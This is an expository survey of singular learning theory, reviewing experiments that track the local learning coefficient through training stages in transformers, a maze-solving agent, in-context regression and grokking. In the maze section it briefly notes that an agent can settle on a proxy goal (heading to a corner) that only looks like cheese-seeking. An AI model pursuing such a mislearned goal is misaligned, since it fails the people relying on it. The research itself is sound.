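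This argument applies to the theoretical LLC only if the weights reach exactly zero, but the estimate can fall earlier. Suppose many weights multiply the same normalized entry, and each feeds a separate output. If the entry's normalization weight is g, moving one of these weights by δ raises the squared error by g²δ², which is a curvature of 2g². With the sampling settings for this model (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), the formula from the previous section gives each such direction a contribution of 0.45 when g is 1 and 0.05 when g is 0.1. The theoretical LLC would stay the same until g reached zero, so a gradual collapse can lower the estimate well before the solution becomes more degenerate in Watanabe's sense.

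During LR3, the collapse also made the model less accurate on inputs much larger than those it usually saw in training, although the model kept improving on typical inputs. A falling LLC measured on the training distribution therefore does not guarantee better performance on other distributions.

Existing theory does not explain these falls. The posterior does not explain why training would visit the more complex solution first, and the same is true of the toy network's transitions that lower both the loss and the LLC. Larsson's argument that noise pushes parameters towards lower LLCs describes roughly this kind of movement, but it does not cover a model trained with Adam whose loss is still falling slightly.

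### A transformer that sorts lists

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLP, small enough that they could inspect both heads completely. Its input is a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, followed by a separator and the same numbers in increasing order, and it must produce the sorted half one number at a time. After 12, for example, the heads should attend most to the smallest number in the list that is greater than 12 and copy it.

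In the first hundred or so steps, the loss drops and the LLC climbs. Both then level off, while the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divide the ranges between them, and the LLC falls.

This arrangement is temporary if neighbouring numbers in the training lists are closer together, 2.2 apart on average instead of 4.7. One head's ranges shrink, and the LLC keeps falling, until the other head copies every number. The head whose ranges shrank then starts to work against copying. Researchers call this copy suppression, after similar behaviour they had seen in GPT-2. Replacing this head's output with its average leaves the accuracy unchanged and raises the loss slightly.

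The heads also divide the numbers between them and the LLC falls in models trained without weight decay, so weight decay does not fully explain the fall. The division of numbers between heads does not fully explain it either, because the LLC fell slightly even in a model with a single head.

Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stage boundaries partly by looking at the heads' weight matrices. They point out that marking only the peaks and troughs of the measured curves would have missed the stage in which the heads overlap.

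After watching the heads change during training, the researchers suspected that the gaps between numbers in the training lists determine the final arrangement. They tested this by training on many altered data sets. Among data sets with similar average gaps, those with the least variable gaps left one head almost switched off, those with more variable gaps produced copy suppression, and those with the most variable gaps produced separate ranges. This directly tests what shapes the circuit, although the researchers did not use the LLC to choose the changes to the data.

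They also continued training finished models on the other kind of list. A model with separate ranges switched to copy suppression, but a model with copy suppression did not switch to separate ranges. They attribute this partly to the copy-suppression model's lower LLC, since they expect a broader basin to be harder to leave. However, they always estimate the LLC on data like the model's own training data, so the two models' LLCs come from different loss functions. Another explanation they give is that a head's ranges can shrink gradually until the head switches role, whereas they see no equally gradual route back.

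### An agent looking for cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* defines its stages by the agent's behavior, so where they begin does not depend on the LLC. It uses regret in place of loss, which makes the posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is the regret of policy w estimated from n recorded episodes.

Those episodes came from earlier versions of the agent, which may have behaved differently from w. The estimate therefore weights each episode by the probability that w would take the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the earlier policy would. The environment's probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel.

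The free energy formula and the crossing point between two solutions then keep the form they had for loss. The proof requires that no episode can beat the best expected return from its starting position through luck, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The theory would place plateaus at local minima that are not global, and there a bound on the noise like the one in Watanabe's theorems must also be checked.

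The experiments use a mouse in a grid of 11×11 open squares. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and in the main setting the reward shrinks by 2% with every extra step. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the experimenters can calculate the regret exactly.

In a typical run, the network stays on each of three policies for a while:

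| Policy | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The experimenters classify a network as following one of these policies when its action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The averages come from 25 runs in a setting they chose because runs most often showed both transitions there.

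In other settings, some runs skipped the middle policy. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese was in the corner in 40% or 30% of episodes, none of the runs stopped at that policy. The theory allows this because some solutions never dominate the posterior.

The middle policy matters for safety because a mouse that always goes to the corner seems to be seeking the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner. If training stops on that plateau, the agent has learned the wrong goal. According to the theory, training might stay there because the right policy has a much higher λ.

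In every run, the estimated LLC also drifted down during the final plateau, although the policy hardly changed. This is the clearest example of the LLC falling without a change in behaviour, because the experimenters could calculate the whole policy instead of sampling its outputs.

### Other runs and other measures

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both transformer experiments with five random seeds. All five language models showed LM1 to LM4, though in three of them the last stage split into two. All five regression models showed the same five stages. The researchers compared the loss and LLC curves across these runs, while the interpretations in the tables come from the main runs.

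They also compared the LLC with two measures of curvature in the regression model, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) and the sum of all its eigenvalues. These revealed only one of the four boundaries. However, this comparison uses the LLC's boundaries as the standard, and curvature has its own turning points. It starts to fall at about step 20,000, in the middle of LR2, while the LLC is still rising and has no boundary there. The model stops getting better at refining its estimate of t from the later examples at about step 23,000, so the fall in curvature may reflect a change that the LLC missed.

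In the list-sorting model, Urdshals and Urdshals measured the combined rank of the matrices that describe what each head attends to and copies. In a version without layer normalization, this rank dropped under weight decay while the model was only 20% accurate. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. In this case, the LLC tracked the useful change more closely than the rank did, though the rank is easier to compute.

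Measures designed for a particular behaviour can also reveal progress that does not show up in the loss. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks in which the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. During the flat stretch, the attention patterns were already improving, the models repeated themselves in their outputs, and their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel. Tracking these changes takes little compute, but researchers must first work out what to look for. Estimating the LLC requires no such knowledge, but doing so throughout the main language-model run took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about six for the training itself.

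### Coincidence and cause

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries first and then searched for measures that changed within each stage. With enough candidate measures, this search could find one that changes in most intervals, although they found none for LM5 and LR5. The grid experiment avoids this problem because its policies do not depend on the LLC.

Even if changes in the estimate and the circuits coincided exactly, this would not show which influences the other. The estimate is computed from the same weights that make up the circuits, so a large reorganization of the weights is likely to change it even if geometry played no part in causing the reorganization. For SLT to explain the reorganization, training would have to favour a solution because it is degenerate. Hoogland and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link and call their evidence "suggestive". In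 the title of an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but they replaced "drives" with "and" in the published version.

Some experiments do intervene, though on other variables. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how much giving extra weight to one training example would change the loss on another. If the posterior is divided between two solutions, this influence includes a term proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of them. The term is largest when the two solutions are equally likely and for examples on which they disagree most, so influence should peak during a transition.

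Lee and colleagues tested this on a deep linear network that learns facts about plants and animals. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Briefly removing an example did the most damage at the predicted peak of its influence. This shows that the timing of data matters, but it is weak evidence for SLT in particular, because Lee and colleagues also derive the changes in influence from how strongly the network has learned each mode, without using a learning coefficient. In language models, they found sudden changes in influence, for example between tokens in repeated patterns, at about the times of known learning stages.

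Gopalani and Hu changed the attention patterns directly, which altered how long the flat stretch lasted. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention was holding the models back. A comparable experiment on geometry would make one solution more degenerate without changing its predictions or the training data, then test whether more training runs reached it, or reached it sooner.

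## Two solutions competing for one task

Two tasks allow a stricter test of internal model selection than the staged training runs of the previous section, because researchers know two competing algorithms for each task, one that memorizes the training data and one that also works on new data. On the first task, a network often learns the general algorithm and later switches to memorizing. On the second, it memorizes first and generalizes much later. A theory of selection should explain both orders.

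### Regression with a limited supply of tasks

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) changed how the hidden vector t is chosen in the regression task of the previous section. Each sequence still has a hidden vector t, now of eight numbers, and up to 16 pairs of x and y with the same noise variance, 0.125. Instead of drawing a new t for every sequence, they drew M vectors once from a bell curve and gave each sequence one of these at random. They call each vector a task and M the task diversity. They trained networks with 23 values of M, from 1 to 32,768, and one network with an unlimited supply of tasks.

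The general solution is ridge regression. Put the inputs seen so far in the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector Y. Ridge estimates t as

(XᵀX + 0.125·I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The added term pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few pairs. If t can be any vector from the bell curve, no other method has a lower expected error. Ridge does not depend on M, and it works equally well on tasks that were never in the training set.

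The specialized solution stores the M training tasks and predicts with a weighted average of them. The weight of a stored task tₘ is proportional to

exp( −4 · Σ (y − tₘ·x)² )

where the sum runs over the pairs so far and 4 is one over twice the noise variance. If the squared errors of one task add up to 1 more than those of another, its weight is smaller by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This mixture has the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution, but it does badly on new tasks, because it can only average the ones it has stored.

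The mixture's advantage is easiest to calculate without the noise. After j pairs, ridge has determined t in j of its eight directions, so its expected squared error is 8 − j, reaching zero after the eighth pair. Averaged over the 16 predictions, this is 2.25. The mixture can identify the task from a single pair, so only its first prediction is poor, and its average error is about 0.5. Noise makes the tasks harder to tell apart. By a rough calculation, each of the first few pairs then cuts the number of candidate tasks about sevenfold. The mixture needs about two pairs to identify one of 64 tasks, three for 362 tasks, and five or six for 32,768. Its advantage therefore shrinks slowly as M grows.

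### The general solution appears and fades

Each network had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Carroll and colleagues trained each one with Adam and no weight decay for 150,000 steps, using 1,024 fresh sequences at each step. They also tracked the loss on new tasks, which is low for the ridge solution and high for the mixture solution.

| Task diversity M | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
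|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Mixture |
| 32 | 3,180 | Mixture |
| 64 | 9,200 | Mixture |
| 128 | 14,700 | Mixture |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks falls towards that of ridge and then rises to that of the mixture. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge. Networks trained on fewer than six tasks go straight to the mixture, and those trained on 362 or more approach ridge and stay there.

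Carroll and colleagues confirmed this with an analysis that did not specify the two solutions in advance. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 fixed sequences and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The second direction matched the difference between ridge and the mixture. The paths of networks with intermediate M bent towards ridge on their way to the mixture, and the bend grew as M increased. Principal component analysis can produce similar curves from a purely random walk, so the researchers trust the bend only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same point.

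### How much the trade-off explains

Carroll and colleagues attribute the pattern to the tradeoff between loss and λ described earlier. With few tasks, the mixture should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so training should go directly to it. With more tasks, the mixture should still have a lower loss, but its LLC should be higher than ridge's because it has more tasks to store, so ridge should come first. With very many tasks, the mixture's advantage in loss should be too small to outweigh its higher LLC before training ends.

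They estimated the LLC of each finished network to check this. The estimates for networks that had learned the mixture rise with M and pass the estimate for ridge at about the values of M where transient ridge begins. This is the best evidence for their explanation because it does not depend on the timing of anything during training.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The mixture's estimated LLC stops rising above M = 32, although the number of tasks to store keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because the networks learn the mixture incompletely. At high M, no run ends at the mixture, so they could not measure its LLC where the explanation most depends on it being large. A standard convergence test also indicated that most of the sampling chains were far from settled. The researchers disregarded the test because the remaining drift was under 2% in 22 of 25 cases,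 but the least settled chains belonged to low-M networks, which had learned the mixture.

The trade-off also gives the wrong timing if n is taken to be the number of sequences seen, which is a more natural reading here than in most experiments because every step uses fresh data. For M = 64, the calculation above puts the mixture's loss roughly 1 below that of ridge. If the LLCs differed by 1,000, the two solutions would balance at about 9,100 sequences, which training reaches in nine steps. The network turned away from ridge at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences. A crossing there would require an LLC difference of about 590,000, nearly half the maximum possible LLC for this network (1.3 million, or half its number of parameters). Treating the squared error as a proper log-likelihood would multiply the loss gap by 64 and make the predicted crossing even earlier.

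The same arithmetic makes it hard to explain why networks with 362 or more tasks never leave ridge. With 362 tasks, the ideal mixture's loss is still more than 0.5 below ridge's. After 153.6 million sequences, the full training run, a gap of 0.5 would outweigh an LLC difference of up to 4 million, three times the maximum. So the posterior should have switched to the mixture long before the end of training, unless the constant terms in the free energy are enormous or the network cannot represent the mixture well.

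Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity a possible cause of networks no longer leaving ridge above a threshold M, since their smaller networks stopped leaving it at slightly lower M. Too little training seems less likely, because near the threshold the loss on new tasks reaches its minimum long before training ends. They also suggest that the networks become less able to change late in training, when the estimated LLC declines in all of them, but they reach no conclusion. The trade-off explains the order of the two solutions and the effect of M on it, but not when the change happens or why it stops happening.

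The order can also be explained without geometry. Carroll and colleagues cite Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model for a related classification task, in which a network learns to use the examples in its input faster than it memorizes. On this account, the general solution comes first because the network learns it faster, whatever its LLC.

### Grokking and the Fourier circuit

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 8 is 5 modulo 12. Researchers train a network on some of the p² possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a small transformer could answer all its training pairs correctly while still failing on the test pairs, and that its test accuracy rose abruptly after much longer training. They named this delayed jump grokking.

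A network can fit the training pairs by storing an answer for each. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer does after grokking. Its circuit treats numbers as angles. For a chosen frequency k, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and b in the same way. Trigonometric identities turn these into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The network then scores every candidate answer c by

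cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/p )

which equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

A single frequency cannot give a confident answer. With p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, whichever frequency the network uses. But that wrong answer differs between frequencies, so adding the scores for several frequencies separates the correct answer widely from the rest. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablating individual frequencies. They also found that the circuit forms gradually during the long period when accuracy on new pairs is still low.

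The same idea works in a simpler network, with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. A neuron that adds cos(2πka/p) to cos(2πkb/p) and squares the sum produces cos(2πk(a+b)/p) along with other terms. Several neurons with shifted angles can cancel the unwanted terms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that each hidden neuron in a two-layer network becomes a cosine wave at a single frequency.

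The details of the circuit vary between trained networks, and researchers have described several variants as different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these variants are versions of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

### Estimates for networks that memorize and networks that generalize

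Memorizing and generalizing solutions can fit the training pairs equally well, so the LLC has to distinguish them. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) tested whether it does. Their networks embedded the two numbers, a and b, combined them in one hidden layer, and had between about 500 and 8,000 neurons. To get pure memorizers, they trained the same kind of network on random answers, with the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). That symmetry was the only rule to learn.

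The estimated LLC was close to 8p for networks that had learned addition. For the memorizers, with p up to 25, it followed 0.8p² apart from a constant offset, where 0.8p² is the number of training pairs (80% of the table). The two formulas give 200 and 500 at p = 25, and would give 424 and 2,247 at p = 53 if both trends continued. The networks that learned addition have the lower LLC, as SLT requires. A badly chosen sampler setting probably doesn't explain the different growth rates, because it would be more likely to rescale both estimates.

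The absolute values agree less well. Panickssery and Vaintrob's theory for a single circuit predicts 4p, half the measured value. To explain the gap, they suggest that the sampler may explore solutions that run two circuits at once. They write the volume law with an exponent of d/2 and call d the learning coefficient, so it is unclear whether their prediction for λ as defined here should be 4p or 2p. The measured value hardly depended on how many frequencies a network used. At p = 53, runs used between four and seven frequencies, and their estimates were within about 10% of one another.

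They also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it closely followed the loss on held-out pairs, although the estimator uses only training pairs. A commenter on their post could not tell from the LLC plot when generalization began, and thought the falling training loss could explain the LLC's rise.

### Exact formulas and an awkward ranking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived formulas for both kinds of solution in a network with one layer of K squaring neurons. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Multiplying its input weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the constant's square changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that matter. If the network reproduces addition exactly and its neurons contribute independently, then

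λ = ½K(3p − 1)

The LLC bounds for memorizing apply to a network early in training, when the input weights have barely moved from their random starting values and only the output weights fit the data. If K is above 2p − 1 and far below p², the LLC lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

With their main settings, p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution has an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,000, and the generalizing solution has one of about 81,000. The basin-selection account requires the generalizing solution to have the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the generalizing solution's LLC. For it to fall below the memorizing LLC, the generalizing solution would have to use fewer than about 340 of the 1,024 neurons, or fewer than about 35 if the memorizing LLC is at the bottom of its range. But in their experiments,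 the final LLC grew in proportion to K, which they interpret as a sign that the extra neurons are not redundant.

Part of the problem is that the formula for the memorizing solution holds the input weights fixed, while the other formula lets all the weights vary. Letting the input weights vary there too would probably raise the memorizing solution's LLC, but the paper does not calculate by how much.

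The measurements support the account better than the formulas do. Across 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak while validation accuracy was still poor, then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The total curvature of the loss peaked at about the same time, so the LLC added little information beyond curvature during grokking. Afterwards, curvature rose again while the LLC continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as weight decay simplifying the network while the directions that still matter become steeper.

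The growth with K is also hard to reconcile with Panickssery and Vaintrob's result that the estimate rises only slightly with network size. For p = 53, their value of 8p is 424, about 190 times smaller than the formula's value for 1,024 neurons. The two groups used different activation functions, which may account for some of the gap, but no one has explained the gap.

Even with the right ranking, SLT would not explain the delay. The trade-off does not favour the earlier solution at any sample size, as with the toy network's transitions that lowered the LLC. Carroll and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that the lower-order terms could allow such a transition. Cullen and colleagues treat the data set as fixed and use the LLC only to say which solution is statistically favoured. They leave the time needed to reach that solution to the dynamics of training.

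### Other explanations of the delay

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces strong outputs from small weights. The network learns the memorizing circuit quickly, but that circuit needs larger weights for every extra training pair. The general circuit takes longer to learn, but the weights it needs do not grow with the number of pairs. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit, provided that the training set exceeds a critical size. They predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalize when training continues on too small a set. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) similarly describes grokking as the weights shrinking among solutions with zero loss.

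This account resembles SLT in structure, with weight size in place of λ, and Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates also imply a critical training-set size. If the memorizer's LLC equals the number of training pairs, the general solution has the lower LLC once there are more than about 8p training pairs, or 424 of the 2,809 possible pairs at p = 53. Watanabe's theorems do not justify this inference, because they assume that λ stays fixed as the data grow.

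An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by storing one layer's weights at a tenth of their effective size and multiplying them by ten inside the network. This would leave the LLC unchanged but cut the weight penalty on that layer a hundredfold, because the penalty depends on the squares of the weights. The experimenter would also have to adjust the learning rate, since the rescaling would alter how fast the layer learns.

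Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, look for the cause in the data. Grokking occurs when training first reaches parameters with low loss on the training pairs but not on the validation pairs, and later moves to parameters with low loss on both. They tested this on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs for training. A random split often puts the pair (a, b) in the training set and (b, a) in the validation set. When they always kept these mirrored pairs together, the same network with the same settings stayed at low validation accuracy in all ten runs. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of mirrored pairs kept together to 70%.

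One reason is that the symmetric split contains less information. By a simple count, if a + b and b + a are the same sum, a random half of the table covers about 3,540 of the 4,753 distinct sums. The symmetric split covers about 2,380, as many as a random 29% of the table would. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with a random 30%, though with a larger p and a different network. The symmetric split may therefore prevent grokking only under certain training settings.

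The result is still a problem for a purely statistical account. The general solution fits the symmetric training set as well as it fits the random one. If Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates carried over to this network, that solution would have an LLC of about 780, compared with about 2,380 for memorizing every distinct sum. The statistical account would then still predict the general solution, but the network did not find it.

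Tian and colleagues' explanation is hard to refute, because a network can only generalize late if some parameters fit the training pairs and not the validation pairs. They inferred the regions' alignment from how many combinations of learning rate and weight decay led to memorizing, because measuring the regions directly would be infeasible. The new split is their most informative result. Some frequencies still stood out in the networks that never generalized, although less strongly than after grokking. A partly concentrated Fourier spectrum is a common diagnostic, but it therefore does not show that generalization is coming.

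### A theory without a singularity

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, share SLT's Bayesian starting point but reach a different kind of answer. They train two-layer networks with weight decay and added noise until the distribution of the weights settles to a posterior. They then use mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the influence of all other neurons on a given neuron with their average effect. In this approximation, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from a single distribution, so the problem reduces to finding that distribution.

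With little data, the distribution has one peak, centred on zero, and no neuron represents anything specific to the task. Past a threshold, new peaks appear at weights that capture a useful feature, and some neurons move to them while others stay behind. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour. With still more data, all the neurons specialize. In a model that learns a cubic function, the threshold depends on

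n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise, d the input dimension, N the width and σₐ² the scale of the output weights. For one choice of function, it lies at about 30. The data required therefore grows like √N, so doubling the width calls for about 41% more examples. For modular addition, they also locate the transition analytically.

Watanabe's theorems keep the number of parameters fixed, but Rubin and colleagues let the width, the input dimension and n grow together. Every neuron then contributes to the free energy, and an integral over the whole distribution of a neuron's weights, rather than a singular point, determines the size of each contribution. Unlike Watanabe's λ, the result need not be a rational number.

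If every neuron adds a fixed amount to the LLC, the estimated LLC should grow in proportion to the width, as Cullen and colleagues found. Their formula also implies proportional growth, so this result doesn't distinguish the two theories. The slope might, because the formula fixes it at (3p − 1)/2 per neuron, or 79 at p = 53, whatever the noise level, while in the mean-field theory it depends on the noise.

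The theory leaves out some of what makes grokking puzzling. To simplify the calculation, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training data with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. The theory also describes where training settles for a given amount of data, as Lavie and colleagues' calculation does for attention. It does not predict how many steps a network spends memorizing a fixed data set.

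### Must the simplest exact fit be a Fourier circuit?

None of these explanations establishes that the solution with the lowest LLC is the circuit Nanda and colleagues found. Levine posed this as an open problem in September 2026. It uses a network of H squaring neurons that must output the correct answer to a + b modulo an odd number p:

f(a, b) = Σⱼ Vⱼ (u′ⱼ(a) + u″ⱼ(b))²

Each neuron j looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them, squares the result and multiplies it by an output vector Vⱼ. The loss is the squared error averaged over all p² pairs, so no solution can memorize the training pairs and fail on unseen ones. With at least 2p − 1 neurons, the network can fit the task exactly with each contributing neuron using only one frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a closed ball of parameters around such a fit, every exact fit with the smallest LLC has this single-frequency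 form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing.

Cullen and colleagues' formula suggests why the answer is not obvious. It depends on how many neurons contribute independently and how many weights each one has, but not on what the neurons compute. A Fourier fit could have a lower LLC than the formula gives, because its neurons are related in special ways, but so could an exact fit that mixes frequencies within a neuron.

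A proof would give the first case in which low LLC forces a mechanism that people can read from the weights. It would apply to trained networks only indirectly, because an exact fit in squared error needs all 26 nonconstant frequencies at p = 53, while Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks used between four and seven. It would also not show whether gradient descent finds the solution with the lowest LLC. A counterexample would mean that, even on this task, the simplest solution in SLT's sense need not be the one that researchers know how to interpret.

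Levine suggests starting with p = 5 and nine neurons, where there are only two frequencies besides the constant one, and using computer algebra either to classify the most degenerate exact fits or to find one that is not a Fourier circuit. No solution appears to have been published by early December 2026, even for that case.

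## Linking geometry to the parts of a network

The LLC is one number for a whole network, so a jump in it cannot show which part of the network changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduces two refinements. A weight-refined LLC is the volume exponent when only one component's weights vary and all other weights stay at their trained values. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution. An experimenter can apply both at once.

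Let v be the component's weights and L′ the average loss on the chosen data. With the other weights fixed, let V(ε) be the volume of settings of v, close to the trained ones, where L′ is within ε of its trained value. The refined LLC is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of

log₂ [ V(ε) / V(ε/2) ]

Like the ordinary LLC, this is the number of extra bits needed to specify v each time the tolerance is halved. The estimator works as before, except that SGLD updates only v and uses batches from the chosen data.

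The refined LLCs of two heads that depend on each other can add up to more or less than the LLC of the pair. For example, K = (u+v)² has an LLC of ½, but varying u alone also gives ½, as does varying v alone, so the refined values add up to 1. K = a²b² also has an LLC of ½ at a = b = 0, but both refined values are zero, because K stays at zero when one variable is fixed at zero and the other varies.

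Data refinement is also difficult because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. The parameters of a network trained on general text are rarely at a minimum for code alone, since the network could usually lower its loss on code by getting worse at everything else.

### Sixteen heads, one at a time

Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found the stages LM1 to LM5. First they sorted its sixteen attention heads by behaviour. They found the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads, and one first-layer head that attends mainly to the current token. They called the other eleven multigram heads, because ablating them mostly hurts the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of a few tokens that may have gaps between them.

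The weight-refined LLCs of the heads began with similar curves and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with K-means, which puts nearby curves together, and the groups matched the head types. The head types came from attention patterns and ablations, so the match isn't circular. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with higher LLCs than the induction heads and the heads that match brackets. This fits the idea that the LLC measures description length, since "repeat what followed last time" is a shorter rule than a long list of phrases. But Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads without the whole history of each head.

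The two induction heads finished training with almost equal weight-refined LLCs. Measured on code from GitHub, one head's LLC was clearly higher, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. Judging selected examples by eye is a loose test, but the ablation did check a prediction made from the geometry.

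### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues found a new circuit by using an unusual choice of data. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but cannot coordinate heads across layers. They then measured the LLC of every head in the two-layer model on this text to gauge how much each head's weights were still involved with simple multigrams.

Until about stage LM3, the result resembled the LLC on ordinary text. After that, it fell relative to the ordinary value in all the heads. The fall was easy to explain in the induction and previous-token heads, which had predicted simple multigrams earlier and then developed other functions. But it was also large in the first-layer multigram heads, although ablation showed that they were involved in multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams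 to passing information to the second layer.

At step 8,500, ablating one of these first-layer heads hurt the prediction of one set of multigrams. By the end of training, ablating the same head hurt the prediction of closing brackets, as did ablating a bracket-matching head in the second layer.

The second check was path patching, which changes the signal between two chosen components and leaves the rest alone. Wang and colleagues replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to that second-layer bracket head. This increased the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the stage where they had predicted the change of role. By the end of training, it had only a small effect on brackets without nesting.

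The third check used K-composition, a score calculated from the weights that measures how much a later head's attention depends on an earlier head's output. During LM4, the score rose between the first-layer and second-layer multigram heads and fell between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads.

This is better evidence than a shared jump in two curves, because the path patching intervened on a connection that the LLC measurements had only suggested. But the resulting circuit is loosely bounded, since it consists of all eleven multigram heads, which is every head outside the induction circuit.

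### Susceptibility as a covariance

A refined LLC requires choosing a kind of data and running the sampler on it, whereas susceptibilities cover thousands of kinds of data with the same samples. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the change in its magnetization in response to a slight increase in the surrounding field. Here the data distribution corresponds to the field.

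Let q be the training distribution and q′ another one, and mix a small fraction h of q′ into q. The loss changes with h, so the posterior around the trained parameters changes too. For a component C, let φ be the rise in the original loss when only C's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, at h = 0, divided by nβ. It equals

χ = −Cov( φ, L′ − L )

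where L and L′ are the losses on q and q′, and the covariance is over the local posterior for the original data. To see why, differentiate the posterior factor exp(−nβL_h) with respect to h. This multiplies it by −nβ(L′ − L), and the change in the normalizing constant subtracts the product of the averages. So nobody has to sample from the changed posterior. For a single token y after a context x, L′ is simply the loss on that token.

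A network with a single weight w illustrates the formula. Suppose the trained value of w is zero, and moving w away from zero changes the loss on three equally common kinds of token by 4w², 0 and −w². The average loss then rises by w². Without a restraint, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), and the variance of w² is 1/(2(nβ)²).

| Kind of token | Change in its loss | Susceptibility × (nβ)² |
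|---|---|---|
| Needs the trained weight | 4w² | −1.5 |
| Does not depend on the weight | 0 | +0.5 |
| Does better when the weight moves | −w² | +1 |

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as expression, meaning that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value as suppression, meaning that the component works against that prediction. The first and third rows fit this interpretation. The second does not, because its value is positive although the weight has no influence on the token. Susceptibilities compare each token with the average token, and Baker and colleagues also subtract each head's mean before analysing them, so a positive value may mean only that a head matters less than usual for that token.

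### Finding the induction circuit again

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the same small language model. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets and made a table with a row for every token and a column for every head. Then they applied principal component analysis to each layer's columns separately.

The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and separated tokens that end words from tokens that start them. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the induction circuit. The two previous-token heads and the current-token head had positive loadings in the first layer, as did the two induction heads in the second. All the other heads had negative loadings. The third component was partly, though less clearly, related to brackets.

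The same result held in four networks trained from different random starts, and earlier work had identified the heads by other means. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so there are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups. If every split were equally likely, the two induction heads would be separated from the other six about once in 127 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a match across both layers and four networks.

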